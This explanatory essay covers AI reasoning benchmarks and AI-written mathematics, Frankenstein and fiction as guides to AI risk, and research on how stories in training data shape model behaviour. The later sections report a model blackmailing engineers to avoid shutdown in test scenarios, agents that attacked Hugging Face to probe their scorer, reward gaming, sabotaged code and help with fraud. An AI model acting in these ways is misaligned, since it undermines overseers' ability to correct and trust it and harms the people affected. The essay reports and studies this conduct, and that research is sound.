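Performance also varied between puzzles. Claude could make the 31 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river-crossing puzzles. The difference in performance is some of their better evidence that the models relied on familiarity, but the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost automatically from the last, whereas the river-crossing puzzle requires choosing who travels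 each time.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the quickest well-known reply, pointed out an embarrassing mistake in the study. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, but the study had marked the models as failing it. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable cases, but noted that the models mostly failed the solvable cases too, from three pairs upwards.

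A 2025 replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, complicates both accounts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs of travellers across a river with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The puzzle is hard when few sequences of moves solve it, however many travellers there are.

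Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. That can't explain the failures at ten discs. By his own estimate, each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), so the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs take roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes before the limit, and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. But that would make them stop early, not make wrong moves, and with ten discs the first wrong move typically came within about 100 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and their model still had difficulty at about eight discs.

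In one test, Lawsen asked models for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. If so, this famous puzzle is a poor way to test whether a model can devise a method.

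### How small errors become a collapse

Giving the models the method didn't help, so they probably failed at carrying it out rather than at finding it. A low error rate is enough to produce an apparent collapse, as the table shows for a solver that gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Discs | Moves | No mistakes, at 99% per move | No mistakes, at 99.9% per move |
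|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The solver's accuracy on a single move is the same in every row. Most people would also make at least one mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves without checking them.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors don't follow this simple rule, because one error is related to the next. They propose that a model must repeatedly pick out the few relevant items from a long string of similar ones, and does so slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up with length, and the model writes something wrong once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case their formula becomes

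accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* measures the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A steep fall after a long run of near-perfect scores therefore doesn't require any change in how the model works.

The full formula, which has one more adjustable number, fitted most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely on one example. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models. He and Raju also found some signs that models switch between inconsistent methods when they do arithmetic, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

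Engineers can greatly reduce such slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in over a million moves without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model, asked repeatedly, and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a set number of votes. They also threw out badly formatted replies, which tended to contain other mistakes.

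Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and there is only one rival answer. If the winner needs a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so there is about a 99% chance that all of the million or so moves will be right. But the people who built the system had decided what counted as a single step, so the result shows that AI can reliably carry out a very long plan, not that it can devise one.

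### Looking inside the models

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku using *circuit tracing*, a way of following which internal features activate which others as the model produces an answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. A feature for Texas became active along the way, and when the researchers replaced it with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model was therefore combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than recalling the answer as a single stored fact.

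More recent models can follow longer chains of steps. *Think Fast* (2026) tested them without letting them write out any working, and found that the best could reliably follow five or six linked steps.

The Anthropic researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolbooks teach. Its explanation apparently came from what people write about addition, so we shouldn't rely on a model's own account of how it thinks.

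*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had found an even less tidy method in other models. Many single neurons, the small units that make up a network, each followed a narrow rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or with certain digits. The models produced the right answer because it satisfied enough of these rules at once. This is the "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, in the paper's full title.

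Critics cite these findings because nothing in them looks like the carrying method, which works for numbers of any length. Defenders also cite them, because the models weren't just looking up sums. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model that treats the last digit separately has found part of the structure of arithmetic.

Both descriptions are accurate. These models had something between a store of examples and a general procedure. So we would expect them to do well on sums they had never seen, but to be less reliable on much longer numbers unless they wrote out their working. The evidence is also patchy, since Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

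### From March to September 2026

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed his grid puzzles so that stored examples would help little. After AI models had mastered the first version, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, changed the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of new interactive environments, similar to small video games, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The scoring compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people need.

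The new test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. People could solve all its environments, while the best AI model scored 0.5% or less. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it was then the only test of general ability in AI agents that models hadn't mastered. In July ARC Prize reported a score of 30% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two September scores come from the same model running in different software. A language model can't play a game by itself, so testers connect it to a *harness*, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can consult. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. It scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information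 the model keeps available during a long task. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the 99.9% score may be a better guide to what people can do with the model, since they can use those features too.

Either score refutes the idea that language models are helpless in situations they haven't been trained on, at least if the situation is a small game. The official scores come from private environments, so the model can't simply have memorised the games. It may still have been trained on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had expanded their training data to target earlier versions of the test. Under Chollet's definition, such training would count against a system, but the score counts only actions taken during the test.

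FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors across FrontierMath and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which makes contamination harder to rule out. Still, corrected errors and leaked problems are unlikely to account for most of the rise.

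### The mathematics manuscripts

An open research problem should be a better test, because nobody knows the answer, but some problems thought to be open have already been solved. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions, which the keeper of a list of Erdős's problems had missed.

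A year later, OpenAI made far bigger claims. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

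By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a single sign error, and revised another fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were significant.

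A person still has to check that a Lean proof proves what the paper says. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, and published a Lean proof with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code didn't match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

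Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the solution would be weaker evidence of the model's originality.

OpenAI has since announced more ambitious results. On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round in. OpenAI also announced a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and it published both results. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it has withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

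A Lean-checked proof of something nobody had proved before can't be a copied answer, even if the model assembled it from known techniques, as human mathematicians often do. The manuscripts would refute the claim that AI merely repeats its training data even if only a fraction of the 372 families held up. But they can't show how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant, without listing the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants that list, and it would help show what kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

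### What the critics say now

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples and that they need to be combined with systems that apply explicit rules. In September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed that Astra is *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. ARC Prize has also said it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

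The new results weaken Marcus's view less than they might seem to, because many recent systems write and run ordinary programs, and a Lean checker is exactly the sort of rule-following system he has in mind. He argued in 2025 that models that improve when they can run code support his case. Shojaee and colleagues, by contrast, say that tools make a model more useful without improving its reasoning. That distinction matters to a psychologist, but a company that uses AI for its accounts will probably not care which part of the system did the arithmetic.

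LeCun still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world works, and that text is a poor way to teach them. Success at mathematics and small games does little to refute this, because neither involves physical tasks such as clearing a table or looking after a toddler. But his claim is about what the present method can eventually achieve, so it gives little reassurance about what the method can already do.

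It is also unclear how well models learn from a few examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn the layout of an unfamiliar space from a prompt and then use it in another task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than smaller models but didn't fully solve the problem. Both are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. Even so, developers train all such models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and children learn to talk without that much.

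### How generalisation changes the forecast

Next year's break-ins are hard to predict without knowing how well AI agents generalise, even though the damage from a break-in is the same whether or not the agents "really" reason. If they could only repeat known attacks, defenders could fix the known weaknesses and expect the danger to level off. But if skills carry over between fields, training a model in mathematics and programming may also make it better at finding weaknesses nobody knew about. Past failures would then be a poor guide too. A forecaster who took the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 as a sign of what models couldn't do would have been badly wrong by September.

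The unreliability of AI models protects against some dangers but not others. An AI that replaces an accountant has to be right nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A plan that needs hundreds of steps in a row to go unnoticed is much more likely to fail because of a mistake. The kind of voting Meyerson and colleagues used could reduce those mistakes, but only if someone, or the AI system itself, can divide the plan into steps that a model usually gets right.

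## Whether Frankenstein and other fiction are a guide to AI risk

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Andreessen names it as a source of the fear that our inventions will destroy us, which he considers mistaken, and people who share the fear treat the novel as an early warning. The plot is worth going over first because the monster in the best-known film version, from 1931, can't talk, whereas the novel's creature reads Milton and argues better than the man who made him.

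### What happens in the novel

Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, works out how to give life to dead matter and builds a man about eight feet tall. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor is horrified and runs away. The creature wanders off, and Victor tells nobody.

The creature hides in a shed beside a cottage and watches the family inside through a crack in the wall. He learns to speak by listening as they teach French to a foreign guest. Then he learns to read, and finds a bag of books that includes *Paradise Lost* and *Werther*, the novel that Leipzig banned. At night he secretly gathers firewood for the family. The blind old father is kind to him when he introduces himself, but the others come home and the son beats him with a stick. Later he saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him.

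After this he strangles Victor's little brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine. A court condemns her to death. Victor guesses the truth but keeps the creature secret because he expects people to think him mad.

The creature then asks Victor to make him a mate, and promises that the two of them will live in the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but when she is half finished he reflects that she hasn't promised anything, that she may be worse than the first creature, and that their children might threaten the human race. He tears her to pieces while the creature watches. The creature kills Victor's closest friend, and then Victor's wife on their wedding night. Victor dies in the Arctic, still chasing the creature.

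### Three ways to read it

In *Frankenstein*, Shelley leaves readers free to think that Victor was wrong to make the creature, or only that he did it badly. The first reading is the familiar one, and Victor mostly agrees with it. He warns the explorer who rescues him against ambition, even the seemingly innocent ambition to make discoveries. But almost his last words are that someone else may succeed where he failed.

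The French sociologist Bruno Latour disagreed with this reading. In his 2012 essay "Love Your Monsters" (reprinted as Latour 2014), he argues that Victor's sin was abandoning the creature, and he quotes the creature's own defence: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Latour was writing about environmental politics, and he wanted inventors to stay responsible for unexpected consequences and to follow them "all the way". For an AI company, that would presumably mean watching what a model does after release and repairing any damage.

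Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* contrasts Latour with Elon Musk, who has called AI "our greatest existential threat" and is also working on space colonies. The article compares Musk's response to Victor Frankenstein running out of the room.

Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version, Victor is only the nervous assistant of his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, who delights in the power the monster gives him and makes more monsters. Loving the monster would not reduce the danger, which comes from the people it serves. Hamilton also defends the original Victor for admitting what he had done and trying to make amends, which seems generous given that Victor let Justine die. But Hamilton's main objection matters for AI, because caring for a system would not stop its owners from using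 it to hurt people.

Lucy Suchman, in *Frankenstein's Problem*, welcomes the move from controlling technology to caring for it, but warns that care is ambivalent too. Latour's reading also assumes that developers can shape the aims of a powerful AI system as parents bring up children. Parents can do this partly because children are born ready to respond, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can shape an AI system's aims nearly as reliably.

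The remaining reading is that the book is about social rejection. The creature starts out kind, but nearly everyone who sees him attacks him, and the one person who treats him well is blind. This may be the best reading of the book, but it seems the least useful for AI, since people don't usually attack chatbots or drive them away. Guillermo del Toro's film version is more sympathetic to the creature than Shelley was. According to Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment*, del Toro removes the creature's murders and has him find true love with the first woman he meets.

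A related idea is that monsters show what a society fears. Tlili (2025) applies this to AI in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggesting, for instance, that people who fear losing control of machines are also anxious about their own independence. That could be true, but it would explain the fear without showing whether the machines are dangerous.

The episode with the mate is closer to current arguments about AI than any of these morals. Victor must decide whether to make something that could multiply, that hasn't agreed to anything, and that he couldn't take back. He chooses caution, and two people die because of it. Readers can't find out whether he chose well, because Shelley didn't write a version in which he finishes the mate, and such a version would only show what she imagined.

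### "Frankenstein complex" and "Frankenfood"

Isaac Asimov began writing about robots around 1939, partly because he was tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker. He called the fear of robots a "Frankenstein complex". He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they put hilts on knives and insulation on wires. The main safeguard in his stories is the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.

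Asimov's own story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows how the phrase "Frankenstein complex" can dismiss a justified fear. In the story, a company has secretly weakened the First Law in a few robots, and one of them has hidden among 62 identical robots. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy all 63. A colleague concedes that her Frankenstein complex is partly justified, but insists that the law has only been modified. The missing robot later attacks her.

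Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" describes people who fear robots, but it doesn't show that their fear is mistaken. Asimov thought the fear was irrational because the safeguards would work, but somebody has to check that for each machine. Developers can't write his First Law into a large language model. They can only train the model towards good behaviour and test the result.

People also use Shelley's title to condemn a technology. The word "Frankenfood" dates from June 1992, when an English professor used it as a joke in a letter, just after American regulators had decided that most genetically modified crops needed no special approval. People can use the word without knowing which gene was changed or what the change does. In the first such food to reach American shops, a tomato, scientists had suppressed a gene that helps to soften ripe fruit. In 2016, a committee of the US National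 Academies examined studies of modified crops and reported that it had found no evidence that food from them was riskier to eat than other food. Labels such as "Frankenstein" and "Frankenfood" let people judge a technology without examining evidence of this kind.

West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) offers a newer version of the dismissal. The blog traces the fear of AI back at least to a minor 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke, and says "AI doomsters" believe that a complex enough system will spontaneously become superintelligent, vengeful and desperate to survive. It attributes this idea to writers' need for a plot and their habit of giving machines human traits. That is a fair criticism of anyone who believes it, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the machine being vengeful.

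An idea can also appear in fiction first and still be right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read before he thought of the chain reaction. Wells wrongly imagined that the bombs would keep exploding for days. Szilard's later warning was worth heeding because of his reasoning about neutrons, and anyone who had dismissed it as something out of Wells would have missed that reasoning.

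### Why a story isn't evidence

Yudkowsky says that more than half the time, when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He explains what is wrong with this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an October 2007 essay now on the site Read the Sequences. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

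Writers choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots. Correcting for that bias wouldn't be enough, because a novelist also has to settle every detail, such as which weapon the hero carries, while a forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, or say "I don't know".

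His more technical objection is that people who start from a film have skipped most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four, and only two more to pick the right one. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will keep us in capsules acts as if they already had the first 98 bits.

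People talk about events in films about AI as if they had really happened, even though hardly anyone believes the films are prophecies. They ask, for example, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" Yudkowsky admits to doing much the same. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

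A novel fails the tests for a sound analogy at the start, because it provides no known case in which the shared features really led to the outcome. This applies to reassuring fiction as much as to alarming fiction, so Asimov's obedient robots are no evidence that safeguards work. Pointing out that *The Terminator* is silly refutes only the film. Yudkowsky worries about this, and says that anyone who wanted to skew the debate would do well to make people begin by refuting *The Terminator*.

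His objection also applies to his own side. Part of the book he wrote with Soares is a fictional story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. Finding the story gripping gives a reader no new evidence, so the book's case has to rest on the arguments in its other chapters.

### What a story can still do

In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Andreessen calls the original "AI doomer", used stories to better effect. One was Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but forgets the word that stops it. He chops it in two, and both halves fetch water. Another was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. A factory machine then kills their son, and his employers pay them £200 in compensation.

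Wiener used the broom to illustrate a way for things to go wrong, not as a precedent. Someone gives an instruction that leaves out things they take for granted, such as that the house should stay dry. Whatever carries out the instruction follows it literally, and works so fast, or is so hard to interrupt, that nobody can correct it in time. Wiener argued that if we can't interfere once a machine has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one "which we really desire".

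Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied in *Science* the same year that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. He may be right, but the danger Wiener described doesn't require a will. The sorcerer's apprentice gets into trouble because his broom, which has no wishes, keeps fetching water after he wants it to stop.

Unlike the plot of *The Matrix*, this mechanism is simple enough to look for in real machines, and researchers have found it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle endlessly and hit the same targets as they reappeared. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% higher than human players. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn how their scorer worked are a more serious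 case, though they also knew they were exceeding their task.

A story like W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" shows that something can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens or how bad it will be. In the story, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Most people who carelessly made that wish would get the money in some ordinary way, but Jacobs needed a death because he was writing a horror story. Most misunderstood instructions to computers likewise do little harm, such as producing a useless spreadsheet. To judge how serious the danger is, we have to study machines and find out how much power they have and whether anyone can stop them.

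### Fiction and public opinion

Fiction could mislead the public even if experts ignored it. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge looked at about 300 works from the 20th and 21st centuries, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Their article *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) lists them roughly like this:

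| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| AI lets us live much longer | We stop being human in the process |
| AI frees us from work | Nobody needs us any more |
| AI gives us company and pleasure | We lose interest in one another |
| AI gives us power over enemies | AI turns that power on us |

In their account, whether a hope turns into the matching fear depends largely on whether people think they are still in control. The scheme fits the old robot stories and many current worries about jobs and companion chatbots. But it describes works from the English-speaking West, and other cultures may imagine AI differently.

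Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then put these eight ideas to a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in Britain. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, which looks like the influence of films. Many also felt unable to affect how AI develops and blamed the power of companies and governments, a view they could easily have formed without films.

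The survey shows how people respond to familiar ideas about AI, but not where they got their attitudes. *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media*, a 2022 study by Karim Nader and colleagues, offers some evidence on that question. Americans who thought that films and television portray AI realistically were more likely to picture it as a possible lover or an apocalyptic robot, and less likely to picture it taking jobs or spying on people. If fiction is responsible, it has changed which dangers people think of, as well as how afraid they are. But the cause could run the other way, since someone who already expects a robot apocalypse may find the films realistic.

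The timing of public concern about AI suggests that fiction isn't the main influence on it at present. The concern that Pew measured jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release. Films that people had known for decades, such as *The Terminator* (1984), can't easily explain that jump, though they may have affected how people interpreted ChatGPT.

### What stories about AI do to AI models

Language models learn to predict text that includes many stories about murderous computers. If someone tells a model that it is an AI and puts it in a dramatic situation, it might behave like the computers in those stories. Fiction would then directly affect AI risk. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' aims.

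In the best-known suspected case of fiction influencing an AI's behaviour, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. It did so in up to 96% of runs in invented test scenarios in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had found the reason, and quoted the company's belief that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The researchers, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), were more careful, writing in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

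They have two pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were playing a character from elsewhere. And a model misbehaved less after they trained it on new stories about AIs that behave well, although the stories were unrelated to the tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, training on such stories and on documents about the company's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

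Neither result shows that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour without using stories. They trained a model on conversations in which it advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 3% or less. They attribute much of the problem to the original safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and so didn't prepare the model to act on its own. On their account, the stories mattered because the safety training had left this gap.

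Researchers have to change the text and train a model from the beginning to find out whether the text matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

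They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had written the artificial documents to match some of the scenarios and held out the rest to see whether any effect would spread.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
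| Added documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Adding documents about bad AIs raised the rate at which the model chose the bad action from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. Guessing would give 50%, so both rates are close to chance. After all four models had the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it has learned to recognise.

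Fiction was also only part of what the experiment tested. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction, and the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI too. When Tice and colleagues used stories alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse than with the other documents. Kutasov and colleagues found stories more useful, perhaps because they used larger models and wrote their stories to illustrate a particular set of principles. Each of the four models in the experiment came from a single training run. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from having the chance to blackmail someone.

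A different kind of experiment offers some support. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers in which models learned to cheat on tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers began by training a model on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So what a model has read about a kind of behaviour can influence what else it does.

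Other characters in fiction may matter more than evil robots. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. Before the training, the model gave harmful advice in 0.3% of the conversations in which a user insulted it. Afterwards it did so in 16% of them, but never when the user was polite.

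In a further experiment with another model, the helpful characters had one odd habit and the dismissive characters had another. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time, so it seems to learn most from characters who resemble it. In early trials, AI characters did not influence the model significantly more than human ones did. If that holds up, removing every killer robot from the training data would leave many of the relevant stories in place. Frankenstein's creature, who secretly helps a family until they beat him, resembles the insulted adviser more than the Terminator does.

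However, one novel is a tiny part of a model's training data, whereas these stories were artificial and made up all of the extra training. The effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed similar stories with ordinary text, in a model without the usual training as an assistant.

Fiction may also do some good. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models tend to avoid playing villains because helpful characters and conflicts that end in insight are common in human writing. Other researchers attribute this to safety training, and the two explanations are hard to separate because developers choose what the safety training rewards.

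Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. This is only limited reassurance, because the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures in leading companies' models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

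The experiments give little support for the idea that writers should stop publishing frightening stories about AI, or that researchers should stop publishing warnings. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it. Writing such examples requires someone to think about what could go wrong.
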